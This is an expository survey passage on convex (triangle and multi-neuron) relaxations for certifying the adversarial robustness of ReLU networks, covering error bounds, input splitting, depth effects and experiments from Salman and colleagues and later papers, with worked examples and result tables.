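Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, analyse networks with one hidden layer. They assume exact pre-activation bounds and an input set with flat faces and no dents (a convex polytope), such as a box. They maximise the rival's lead over the correct class, which is the margin with its sign reversed, so the relaxation error becomes the LP's maximum minus the true maximum. If neuron $i$ enters the lead with weight $r_i$, their limit is

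$$\text{error} \;\le\; \sum_i [r_i]_+\, h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{-l_i u_i}{u_i - l_i},$$

where $[r_i]_+$ is $r_i$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and $h_i$ is the triangle's greatest error from the previous section. Neurons with negative weights add nothing, because the triangle never allows an output below the real one.

Anderson and colleagues derive this limit from a longer formula that includes the distance between the input that maximises the true lead and the input that maximises the relaxed lead. They set this distance to zero because they expect a worst-case input for the network to be a worst case for the relaxation too. The short limit holds even without this assumption. Let $\tilde x$ be the input at which the LP reaches its maximum. The network's true lead at $\tilde x$ cannot exceed the true maximum, so the error is at most the relaxed lead minus the true lead at $\tilde x$. At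 that input, each relaxed output is too high by some amount between 0 and $h_i$. Multiplying these amounts by the weights and adding them up gives the limit.

In network A both neurons have $h = 1$ and weight 1, so the limit is 2, twice the actual error.

### Splitting the input set

A verifier can also split the input set into pieces, solve one LP per piece with freshly computed bounds, and keep the largest maximum. The result is still safe, because every allowed input lies in some piece. Anderson and colleagues prove that for networks with one hidden layer, it is never worse than the result without splitting, though a badly chosen split may not improve it.

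Cutting the input set wherever a hidden neuron's pre-activation is zero removes the error entirely. Within each piece, every neuron is either always on or always off, so one of its bounds is 0 and its triangle shrinks to a line segment on the graph of the ReLU. The LP for each piece is then exact, and the largest of the pieces' maxima is the true maximum over the whole input set. With $n$ neurons there can be $2^n$ pieces, one for each on/off combination in the exact problem.

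To save time, a verifier may split on a single neuron. That neuron's term then disappears from the limit on both halves, while the other terms do not grow. The lowest limit comes from removing the largest term, so Anderson and colleagues choose the neuron

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \; [r_i]_+\, h_i.$$

Finding the neuron to split on takes one pass through the neurons, and each half needs only one extra linear constraint. The verifier can split on several of the highest-ranked neurons at once, or apply the ranking rule again to the piece with the largest LP maximum.

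The rule gives the best guarantee, but it may not give the smallest error. For example, if a network has the same inputs and hidden neurons as network A but its output is $g = 2z_1 + z_2$, the terms in the limit are 2 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2, so the rule selects neuron 1. The true maximum of $g$ is 4.

| Split on | Limit on the error | LP maximum | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 5 | 1 |
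| neuron 1 (the rule's choice) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| neuron 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The LP reaches 5 at $x = (1, 1)$, where $\hat z_1 = 2$ and $\hat z_2 = 0$. The triangle relaxation has no error at its right-hand corner, so neuron 1 is exact there and neuron 2 causes the whole error. Splitting on neuron 1 keeps this input in one of the halves and leaves neuron 2's bounds unchanged. Splitting on neuron 2 would have solved the problem, but the guarantee for that split is weaker.

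Choosing neurons by the actual LP maximum is much harder. Anderson and colleagues prove that finding the best set of $n_p$ first-layer neurons to split on is NP-hard. They start from the problem of choosing $K$ sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible, which is known to be hard. Similarly, choosing which neurons to split on also decides which ones stay relaxed, and those should together cause as little error as possible. The paper's introduction describes finding even the best two-part split as NP-hard, but the proposition is about choosing sets of neurons. To find the best single neuron, the verifier can try each in turn, solving two LPs per neuron.

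### Depth

The limits above apply to one hidden layer. For deeper networks, Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues (2026) compare the scores a network computes with the scores the LP's constraints allow in *The Cost of Relaxation*. They call the relaxation "complete, but unsound" because it allows outputs that the network cannot produce. In the usual terminology, the relaxation is sound but incomplete.

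For a given input $x$ the network has one vector of scores $f(x)$, while the constraints allow a whole set of them, $R(x)$. The worst-case error is the largest difference in any score, over all inputs in the box:

$$E = \max_{x \in X}\; \max_{\tilde y \in R(x)} \|\tilde y - f(x)\|_\infty.$$

A margin is the difference between two scores, so the relaxed margin at any input is at most $2E$ below the true margin. The relaxation error therefore cannot exceed $2E$, but it can be much smaller, because $E$ may occur at an input where the margin is large.

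To estimate $E$, Papamichail and colleagues replace every ReLU by its chord. The resulting chord network is a linear function of the input, and the LP's constraints allow its output. Suppose that every neuron is unstable, number the weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$, and let $Q_i$ be the diagonal matrix of the chord slopes $u/(u-l)$ in layer $i$. Then

$$\tilde f(x) = Q_L W_L \cdots Q_1 W_1\, x \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{L} \big(Q_L W_L \cdots Q_{i+1} W_{i+1}\big)\, Q_i\,(b_i - l_i).$$

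The paper's own version of this formula omits the factor $Q_i$ before $(b_i - l_i)$.

The distance between $\tilde f(x)$ and $f(x)$ at any input is a lower bound on $E$. Papamichail and colleagues assume that the box contains the origin and shift the scores so that $f(0) = 0$, which gives $E \ge \|\tilde f(0)\|_\infty$. For the upper bound, they also apply a ReLU to the scores, so no score is negative. Interval arithmetic then gives the same limits for the network and the chord network, because the chord and the ReLU both map $[l, u]$ to $[0, u]$. Two numbers between 0 and $u$ differ by at most $u$, so the distance is at most $\|u_L\|_\infty$, the largest upper limit for any score. Their theorem covers only the chord network, but the entire triangle lies between 0 and $u$, so the same argument shows that $E$ is at most $\|u_L\|_\infty$.

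The chord network for network A is $\tilde f(x) = x_1 + 2$. At the origin it outputs 2 while network A outputs 0, so $E$ is at least 2. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 on $E$. The true value of $E$ is 2, but the LP overstates the maximum of $f$ by only 1, because the deviation is largest at the origin and $f$ reaches its maximum where $x_1 = 1$.

Papamichail and colleagues conclude from the formula for $\tilde f(0)$ that the error grows exponentially with depth if every entry of $Q_i W_i$ has absolute value at least 1, since each layer multiplies the earlier terms by another matrix. Their argument makes exponential growth plausible but does not prove it, because entries with opposite signs can cancel. For example, the row $(1, -1)$ times the column $(1, 1)$ is 0.

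They also tested 30 random networks, one for each depth from 1 to 30 hidden layers. Each layer had between 2 and 100 neurons, with weights and biases drawn uniformly from $[-1, 1]$, and the input box had radius 0.025 around the origin. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in both bounds and in the average distance between the two networks' outputs was consistent with exponential growth. The stated condition cannot explain this result, because the weights are at most 1 in size and the chord slopes of unstable neurons are below 1, so every entry of $Q_i W_i$ for those neurons is below 1. The growth more likely occurs because each neuron in a wide layer adds up many such terms.

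Exponential growth in $E$ need not make verification exponentially harder. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies both the error and every margin by ten, so no verdict changes. To allow for this, Papamichail and colleagues divided the average distance by the upper bound $\|u_L\|_\infty$. The ratio still rose roughly linearly with depth, which suggests that scale does not explain all of the growth. However, they computed the chords for a box of radius 0.025 but drew the 100,000 test inputs from the much larger range $[-1, 1]$. The chords are not valid upper limits outside the small box, so these averages do not measure the relaxation error within it. The lower bound at the origin does not have this problem.

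### The radius of the box

Papamichail and colleagues report that the error grows linearly with the radius of the input box. They measured this and did not prove it, but a first-layer neuron shows why it is plausible. Let $\hat z^0$ be its pre-activation at the original image and $w$ its weights. For a box of radius $\varepsilon$, the bounds are $\hat z^0 \pm \varepsilon \|w\|_1$. Substituting them into the formula for the triangle's greatest error gives

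$$h = \frac{\varepsilon \|w\|_1}{2} - \frac{(\hat z^0)^2}{2\,\varepsilon \|w\|_1} \qquad \text{when } \varepsilon\|w\|_1 > |\hat z^0|,$$

and $h = 0$ for smaller boxes, in which the neuron is stable. Once the neuron becomes unstable, its error rises from zero and approaches a straight line of slope $\|w\|_1/2$. In later layers the bounds also depend on the errors of earlier ones, so the formula does not carry over directly.

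Papamichail and colleagues took their measurements on two small trained networks, one for MNIST with 32 hidden neurons and one for Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in the same format) with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. For one image per class, they raised the radius from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and drew 10,000 random inputs from each box. The average distance between the real and chord networks' scores grew about linearly with the radius for every class.

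They also counted how often the two networks chose different classes. This share stayed low up to a threshold radius that varied by class, then rose steeply, and was close to 1 at radii of 0.5 and above. If the networks disagree anywhere inside a box, the LP cannot certify that box, because either the real network changes its label there or the constraints allow scores that would change it. Agreement is only weak evidence that the LP can certify the box, since the LP minimizes the margin over all allowed outputs and the chord network supplies only one per input. A radius of 0.5 is five times the 0.1 that Tjeng and colleagues used on MNIST.

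### Functions that no network makes exact

Many networks can compute the same function, and the LP may be exact for one and loose for another, so a designer might avoid the error by choosing the right network. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is possible. The network must compute the function everywhere, and its relaxed bounds must equal the function's true range on every box.

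ReLU networks compute continuous piecewise linear functions, and for those with one input, relaxations can often be exact. Interval arithmetic can be exact for all such functions that never fall or never rise, but not for $|x|$. The triangle relaxation can also be exact for all convex ones, whose slope never decreases. A convex function of this kind is a straight line plus one ReLU with a positive weight for each bend. The triangle is the convex hull of each of these ReLUs, and for convex functions of one variable, adding the hulls gives the hull of the sum. Each ReLU may open to the left or to the right without affecting exactness. Linear bound propagation with the lower slope fixed at 0 can also be exact for these functions, but only with one choice of directions. Baader and colleagues leave open whether the triangle can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one input.

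For every finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, $\max(x, y)$, the triangle relaxation is inexact on some box. This is surprising because the function is easy to bound by hand. It never decreases when an input increases, so its range on a box follows from its values at two corners.

The proof looks at a small part of the input space. A finite ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is linear on each. Somewhere on the line $x = y$ there is therefore a small square in which every ReLU either stays in one state or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues show that inside this square a much simpler network can replace the original, however deep it was, without loosening the relaxation. The replacement has the form

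$$b + w_x x + w_y y + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y).$$

To equal the maximum, it must be $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. After rescaling the square to $[0,1]^2$, the pre-activation $x - y$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and the chord gives

$$y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) \;\le\; \frac{x + y + 1}{2}.$$

At $x = y = 1$ the right-hand side is 3/2, while the true maximum is 1. The replacement is at least as tight as the original network, so the original cannot be exact either.

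The same calculation on a square of side $s$ gives an error of $s/2$, but the proof puts no lower limit on $s$, so the error that no network can avoid may be tiny. An earlier theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev shows that for any continuous function on a bounded domain, and any tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function in such a way that even interval arithmetic on the network is correct to within that tolerance. The width of these networks grows without limit as the tolerance shrinks. Baader and colleagues note that interval methods fail in practice on realistic networks, so the theorem offers little help with ordinary trained ones.

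### Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle relates each ReLU's output only to its own pre-activation. A multi-neuron relaxation may also relate it to other neurons in the same layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that this is enough to bound the maximum exactly. In the network $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, a second neuron carries $y$ forward unchanged. On the unit square, the convex hull of the ReLU's output together with both pre-activations includes the inequality

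$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) \;\le\; 1 - y.$$

Adding $y$ to both sides gives the correct upper bound of 1. The neuron that carries $y$ is stable, so a relaxation that groups only unstable neurons would omit this inequality and again give a bound of 3/2.

The relaxation of the same network is also exact on every other box, because the network has one hidden layer and its output is a linear function of the variables in the hull. A linear function over a convex hull reaches its minimum and maximum at points of the original set, which here are values the network actually computes. For more inputs, Mao and colleagues nest the construction, taking the maximum of the first two, then of that result and the third, and so on.

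The result extends to every continuous piecewise linear function. For any such function and any convex polytope of inputs, there is a network that computes the function on that polytope and whose output a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. The network includes extra neurons that copy the input forward, so the relaxation can relate the values in later layers to the input.

This theorem fixes the input set before choosing the network, whereas Baader and colleagues require one network to be exact on every box. The difference matters. On the unit square alone, the network

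$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - y - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)\big)$$

also computes the maximum, and even interval arithmetic gives its exact range, $[0, 1]$. The outer ReLU simply cuts off anything above 1, which works only because the designer already knew the answer for that square. The maximum itself is better evidence for multi-neuron relaxations, since there a single network is exact on all boxes.

These results do not make a multi-neuron relaxation exact for a network that someone else has trained. Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large for some networks, even if the relaxation uses the full convex hull of each layer. In their example, the first layer maps the square $[-1,1]^2$ to a set of points $(u_1, u_2)$ that includes $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ but not their midpoint $(1, 1)$. The remaining layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, whose true minimum over the reachable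 points is 1. The convex hull contains the midpoint, where the value is 0, so the relaxed minimum is too low by at least 1. Scaling up the output weights makes the error as large as desired. This also scales the true outputs, but Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large in relative terms too.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the problem either, unless the relaxation covers the whole network. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, one can separate the two halves of the example with enough layers that leave their inputs unchanged, so that the relaxation never covers both halves at once. Relaxing all the layers together would give exact bounds, but it is no easier than exact verification.

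Splitting the input set also makes a multi-neuron relaxation exact, as it did for the triangle, and may require fewer pieces. Mao and colleagues prove that the number of pieces needed never exceeds the number of on/off patterns that occur in the input set. They state that a single-neuron relaxation needs at least that many, but this cannot hold for every network. The output $g$ in the table above has four patterns, and the triangle became exact after a single split into two pieces. Interval arithmetic cannot be made exact for $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$ on the unit square with any finite number of smaller boxes. The box at the top right corner always contains some $[p, 1] \times [q, 1]$ with $p < 1$, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of at least $2 - p$ there instead of 1.

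### Equal limits, different errors

Networks with the same worst-case limit can have different errors. Compare network A with a second network that has the same input box and the same output $f = z_1 + z_2$, but whose hidden neurons are $\hat z_1 = 2x_1$ and $\hat z_2 = 2x_2$. In both networks, each pre-activation ranges over $[-2, 2]$, and interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 for the output. The formula for one hidden layer uses only the pre-activation bounds and the output weights, so it limits the error to 2 for both networks. In the second network, the two neurons depend on different inputs and can both reach 2 at once, so the true maximum is 4 and the LP is exact, whereas in network A they cannot both reach 2 at once, and the error is 1.

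Training changes all of these quantities. Tang (2022) studied how weights, layer sizes, depth and the choice of linear bounds affect the gap in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, and concluded that tightness can depend heavily on the trained network's configuration. The networks that Mao and colleagues construct to have huge errors may not resemble trained networks. Finding the error on a particular trained network requires solving the LP and comparing its minimum margin with the exact minimum. If the exact minimum can't be computed, subtracting the LP minimum from the lowest margin found by an attack gives an upper limit on the error.

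## Experiments that solve the linear program to optimality

A fast verifier can fail on a robust image for two reasons. The linear program (LP) may be too loose to prove robustness, or the verifier may solve it only approximately. In the three-neuron extension of network A, computing the third neuron's bounds with LPs instead of interval arithmetic reduced the error by 0.625. The remaining 0.5 came from the triangle relaxations, so a better solver could not remove it.

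In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues solved the tightest LP of its kind exactly and measured how much error was left. They were testing whether most of the error on trained networks came from approximate solving, which would make faster LP solvers worth building, or from the triangle relaxation, which verifiers would then need to replace.

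### A common framework for single-neuron relaxations

To know which LP is the tightest, they first needed a description that covered the existing methods. In their framework, a verifier encloses each activation function $\sigma$ between a convex function below and a concave function above:

$$\underline{\sigma}(\hat z) \;\le\; z \;\le\; \overline{\sigma}(\hat z) \qquad \text{for } l \le \hat z \le u.$$

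The best lower function is the greatest convex function that never exceeds $\sigma$, and the best upper function is the smallest concave function that never falls below it. For an unstable ReLU, these are the ReLU itself and the chord, so the best choice is the triangle. Interval arithmetic, Fast-Lin, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's dual method all fit the framework; they either use looser functions or solve the resulting problem approximately. Salman and colleagues note that DeepZ, another verifier, gives the same numbers as Fast-Lin, and that DeepPoly gives the same numbers as CROWN.

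The framework also covers the dual method of Dvijotham and colleagues, although that method starts from the exact problem. For ReLU networks, its best bound equals that of the triangle LP, and Salman and colleagues extend this result to other activations, including the sigmoid, tanh, and max pooling over windows that do not overlap. The result holds because, once the multipliers are fixed, the activation function affects the bound only through the minimum of a linear function over its graph. This minimum is the same over the graph's convex hull, so using the exact graph does not tighten the bound.

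Salman and colleagues call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier. It does not apply to verifiers that relate several neurons to each other or split the problem into cases.

### Three ways to solve the same relaxation

The experiments compare three verifiers that use the same triangles but spend different amounts of effort on them:

- The fast method (LP-GREEDY) is Wong and Kolter's algorithm with fixed slopes. It uses no LP solver.
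- The intermediate method (LP-LAST) takes the pre-activation bounds from the fast method but solves the final LP exactly.
- The full LP (LP-ALL) also solves two LPs for each hidden neuron's bounds.

The improvement from the first method to the second shows how much the fast method loses in the final step, and the improvement from the second to the third shows how much it loses through loose bounds on hidden neurons. The remaining gap between the full LP and the exact answer is the error of the relaxation.

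For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, verifying each image with the full LP requires solving up to 400 LPs for the bounds and nine for the margins, or about four million for the 10,000 MNIST test images. Salman and colleagues solved around 100 million LPs in total on a cluster of 1,000 machines, which took more than 22 CPU-years, or about seven seconds per LP.

The exact robustness is often unavailable, so the experiments also compute an upper bound on it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that makes a wrong label more likely, and moves any pixel that leaves the box back to its edge. PGD can miss counterexamples, so it may make a network look more robust than it is.

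### Certified error at a fixed radius

The first experiment measured robust error on MNIST, the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that an attacker can make it misclassify within the box. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and a verifier gives an upper bound, the certified error, by counting every image it cannot certify. The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, run with a one-hour time limit, gives both bounds, which are equal when it settles every image.

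Salman and colleagues trained the networks in three ways. Normal training uses only the original images, and adversarial training uses images altered by PGD. Training against the relaxation replaces the margins with the fast method's lower bounds on them. In the last two cases, the radius was the same for training and testing. The table gives the results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

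| Training | Radius | Error on original images | Found by PGD | Exact solver | Full LP | Fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
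| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| Against the relaxation | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

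For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, solving every LP to optimality lowered the certified error from the fast method's 71.34% to 61.59%. The exact solver proved that the robust error is at most 34.37%. At least 27 of every 100 test images were therefore robust but could not be certified with the full LP. The fast method overestimated the robust error by at least 36.97 points, and the full LP removed 9.75 of them.

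On the normally trained network at radius 0.05, the full LP comes within four points of the exact solver's upper limit. That limit may be far above the true value, because the exact solver ran out of time on about 41% of the images, so this network may not be an exception.

A network with a single hidden layer separates the two causes more clearly, because a formula gives its exact pre-activation bounds. Salman and colleagues tested one with 500 hidden neurons, adversarially trained at radius 0.1. Solving the final LP exactly reduced the certified error from 67.50% to 60.14%, while the exact solver bounded the robust error between 14.36% and 30.81%. The remaining gap of at least 29 points comes from the triangle relaxation alone.

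Salman and colleagues conclude that solving the LP exactly does not significantly close the gap. Their results support this for normally and adversarially trained networks, although the improvement is not negligible. In the seven tests of these networks, the full LP reduced the fast method's overestimate of the robust error by at most about 45%.

The conclusion holds less well for networks trained against the relaxation. At radius 0.1 the full LP removed 28% of the fast method's excess, but at radii of 0.2 and above it removed between 78% and 95%. At radius 0.3 it came within a third of a percentage point of the exact answer, so approximate solving caused nearly all of that excess. Salman and colleagues give this result little weight because the improvement was only four to seven percentage points and the networks were already poor classifiers. The network at radius 0.3 misclassified 39%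 of the original images.

### The largest radius each method can certify

The second experiment looked for the largest box around an image that contains no counterexample. A search found the largest radius each verifier could certify, which is a lower bound on the true radius. The smallest radius at which PGD found a counterexample is an upper bound.

Network A shows how relaxation error reduces the certified radius. As before, the correct class has the constant score 2.5 and the rival's score is $f$, but the inputs now range over $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. The true maximum of $f$ is $2\varepsilon$, so the network is robust for every radius below 1.25. The LP's maximum is $3\varepsilon$, so it certifies only radii below about 0.83, two-thirds of the true limit. The fast method gives the same radius as the full LP because the bound $f \le 3\varepsilon$ uses only the chords and the limits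 of the box.

Because the full LP takes so long to solve, Salman and colleagues used only ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The training radii were 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, for CIFAR-10. The table shows some of their results, with radii averaged over the ten images. The small convolutional network has two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons. The last column gives the percentage by which the full LP's radius falls short of the attack's, as a median over the images.

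| Network | Training | Fast method | Intermediate | Full LP | PGD attack | Shortfall of full LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Normal | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 61% |
| | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 44% |
| | Against the relaxation | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 26% |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | Normal | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 63% |
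| | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0220 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Normal | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 44% |
| | Adversarial | 0.0243 | 0.0265 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 25% |
| | Against the relaxation | 0.0673 | 0.0723 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 43% |

A shortfall of 61% means the certified radius is about 2.6 times smaller than the radius at which the attack succeeds, and a shortfall of 79% means it is about 4.8 times smaller. Salman and colleagues found that this factor was between 1.5 and 5 for MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, and below 1.5 for those trained against the relaxation. On CIFAR-10 it was roughly 1.5 to 2 for all three kinds of training. Networks with random weights also had large shortfalls, so normal training does not create the problem.

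On the normally trained network with nine hidden layers, the full LP certified a radius about a third larger than the fast method. About 85% of that improvement came from better bounds on the hidden neurons, and the rest from solving the final LP exactly. The full LP still closed only about 13% of the gap between the fast method's mean radius and the attack's. Across all the trained networks, it closed between 5% and 29% of the gap.

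The LP radii are also less precise than they appear in the table. To save time, the search stopped once its steps were smaller than 5% of the fast method's radius. For the small MNIST network trained against the relaxation, both LP methods give a radius exactly 5% above the fast method's, so any difference between the two LP methods may have been too small for the search to detect.

Salman and colleagues attribute the remaining looseness to ignoring the dependence between neurons, to error building up from layer to layer, and to the number of unstable neurons. In their tests, the shortfall grew with depth, from 33% with two hidden layers to 64% with nine for adversarially trained MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer.

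### Attack radii are not exact radii

Li and colleagues state in their survey that the radius certified by the full LP is usually 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the one found by complete verification. The experiment above found the same range, but it compared the LP with PGD. Salman and colleagues used the exact solver only to measure robust error at fixed radii, so they had no exact radii to compare. The true radius lies between the LP's radius and the one found by PGD, so the factor measured with PGD is an upper limit on the factor in the survey.

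The gap between the two factors depends on how often PGD misses a counterexample. On the networks trained against the relaxation, where the exact solver finished, PGD accounted for 93% to 98% of the robust error. On the adversarially trained network with one hidden layer, PGD found an error of only 11.51%, while the exact solver proved that the robust error was at least 14.36%. PGD therefore missed at least 19.8% of the vulnerable images on that network.

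A mixed-integer program can also compute the radius directly. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) makes the size $t$ of the change a variable and minimises it, subject to the rival class scoring at least as high as the correct class. The smallest $t$ over all rivals is the exact radius. The paper does this to build test cases known to be robust, which developers can use to check their verifiers. Computing both these radii and the full LP's radii for the same images would give the ratio that Li and colleagues describe.

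### Why training against the relaxation reduces the gap

At radius 0.1, the full LP overstated robust error by 2.8 percentage points for the MNIST network trained against the relaxation, and by at least 27 points for the adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The first network was both easier to verify and slightly more robust, with an exact robust error of 14.45% against at least 16.25% for the second.

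The verifier's lower bound is the true minimum margin minus the relaxation error, so training can raise the bound by making the network more robust or the relaxation tighter. Adversarial training computes its loss only from the network's actual outputs on altered images, so the loss does not directly penalize relaxation error.

An unstable neuron lowers Wong and Kolter's bound. Training can recover this loss by reducing the neuron's weight in the backward pass, narrowing its pre-activation bounds, or shifting them so that the neuron becomes stable. Consistent with this, Tjeng and colleagues' network trained against an LP bound had less than a quarter as many unstable neurons as their adversarially trained one.

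The advantage is specific to the verifier used in training. According to Li and colleagues, networks often certify poorly under a verifier they were not trained for. Their example is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common prediction. A network trained for randomised smoothing predicts well on noisy images but may have many unstable neurons and loose linear relaxations.

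The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. Training against the relaxation gave the smallest shortfall on only one of the four architectures. For the small convolutional network, the shortfall was 43%, against 25% with adversarial training, though the certified radius was nearly three times as large. The large difference between the training and test radii may be one reason. Training tightened the relaxation at a radius of about 0.031, but the full LP's limit for this network was 0.078 and the attack's was 0.157. More neurons are unstable at these larger radii, and the training objective did not limit their errors. With ten images per network, chance may also account for some of the variation.

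*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach and adds the LP's relaxation gap at each training point to the training loss as a penalty. Its networks replace complicated functions inside larger optimisation problems, where a loose LP slows the mixed-integer solver. Two other penalties reduce the width of the pre-activation bounds and the number of unstable neurons.

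### Evidence since 2019

The 2019 figures apply to single-neuron relaxations of ReLU networks, with boxes as input sets and networks that are small by current standards. No later study seems to have solved the full LP on a comparable range of networks. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can handle networks with up to about 10,000 neurons and six layers without special training, and about 100,000 neurons with it. Such verifiers may now settle many of the images on which the exact solver ran out of time in 2019, which would give a new study more exact answers to compare with the LP.

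Recent papers mostly compare the LP with tighter relaxations. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) keeps the triangle constraints and adds constraints on selected products of neuron values. With the same pre-activation bounds, this method must certify every image that the LP certifies, and it certified more in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The additional images are robust, so their number is a lower bound on how many robust images the LP failed to certify. The total could be larger because the tighter relaxation is also incomplete.

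*(DNN)²* (2026) compares exact answers with bounds from a different convex relaxation, which uses matrices of products between neuron values. It reports that the bound matched the mixed-integer optimum on 95% of verification instances. A convex relaxation can therefore often be exact on the networks tested, but this result does not measure how far the triangle LP falls short on them.

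## Experiments that tighten or split the relaxation

Even the full LP leaves many robust images uncertified, because its triangles allow values that the network never produces. Later methods either add constraints that exclude some of these values or split the problem into cases in which fewer neurons need a triangle. Each method removes a particular source of error, so the number of extra images it certifies is a lower bound on how many that source had left uncertified.

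### Using each input of a neuron

The triangle relates a neuron's output only to $\hat z$, the weighted sum of its inputs, so it allows the same error for all inputs with the same sum. Suppose a neuron adds up $n$ inputs, each between $-1$ and 1, with $n$ even. If half of them are 1 and the rest are $-1$, the sum is 0 and so is the real output, but the triangle allows any output up to $n/2$. This point is a corner of the input box, where the convex hull of the neuron's graph over its individual inputs contains only the real output. A relaxation that uses this hull therefore has no error there.

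*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* describes this hull with explicit inequalities. Let input $x_i$ have weight $w_i$, let $v_i$ be the end of its interval where $w_i x_i$ is smallest, and let $v'_i$ be the other end. For a set $I$ of inputs, let $P(I)$ be the pre-activation when the inputs in $I$ are at $v_i$ and all the others are at $v'_i$. The upper limits on the output are then

$$z \;\le\; \sum_{i \in I} w_i (x_i - v_i) \;+\; P(I)\,\frac{x_q - v_q}{v'_q - v_q}$$

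for every set $I$ and further input $q$ with $P(I) \ge 0$ and $P(I \cup \{q\}) < 0$. These two conditions make the limit valid. The first keeps the right-hand side from falling below 0, and the second keeps it from falling below $\hat z$.

In network A, the limits are $z_1 \le x_1 + 1$ and $z_1 \le x_2 + 1$ for neuron 1, and $z_2 \le x_1 + 1$ and $z_2 \le 1 - x_2$ for neuron 2. Each chord is only the average of its neuron's two limits. Adding $z_1 \le x_2 + 1$ to $z_2 \le 1 - x_2$ gives $f \le 2$, the true maximum. Each inequality still involves only one neuron, but the two added here contain $x_2$ itself, so the $x_2$ terms can cancel.

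A neuron with 20 inputs can have about 1.8 million of these limits, far too many to put into an LP, so the verifier first solves the triangle LP and then looks for a limit that the solution violates. For each input, it computes how far $x_i$ lies from $v_i$ towards $v'_i$, as a fraction of the interval. It adds inputs to $I$ in increasing order of this fraction while $P(I)$ stays non-negative, and the first input that would make it negative becomes $q$. The result is the lowest of all the limits at that point, so an output that satisfies it satisfies the rest. Sorting the inputs takes time proportional to $n \log n$, and the paper proves that a faster version takes time proportional to $n$. At the LP solution $x = (1, 0)$ of network A, where both relaxed outputs are 1.5, the search returns the two limits that add up to $f \le 2$.

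The paper tested the inequalities in two verifiers. OptC2V adds the most violated inequality for each neuron to the triangle LP and solves it again, for three rounds per bound. FastC2V uses linear bound propagation and replaces a neuron's chord with one violated inequality. The table gives the number of images each method certified against box attacks, with the mean time per image in brackets. The images are the first 1,000 in the test set, excluding those the network misclassified. The last column counts the images for which gradient descent found no counterexample.

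| Network | Propagation | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six layers of 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, nine layers of 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 162 (0.9 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 242 (23 s) | 436 (55 s) | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
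| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

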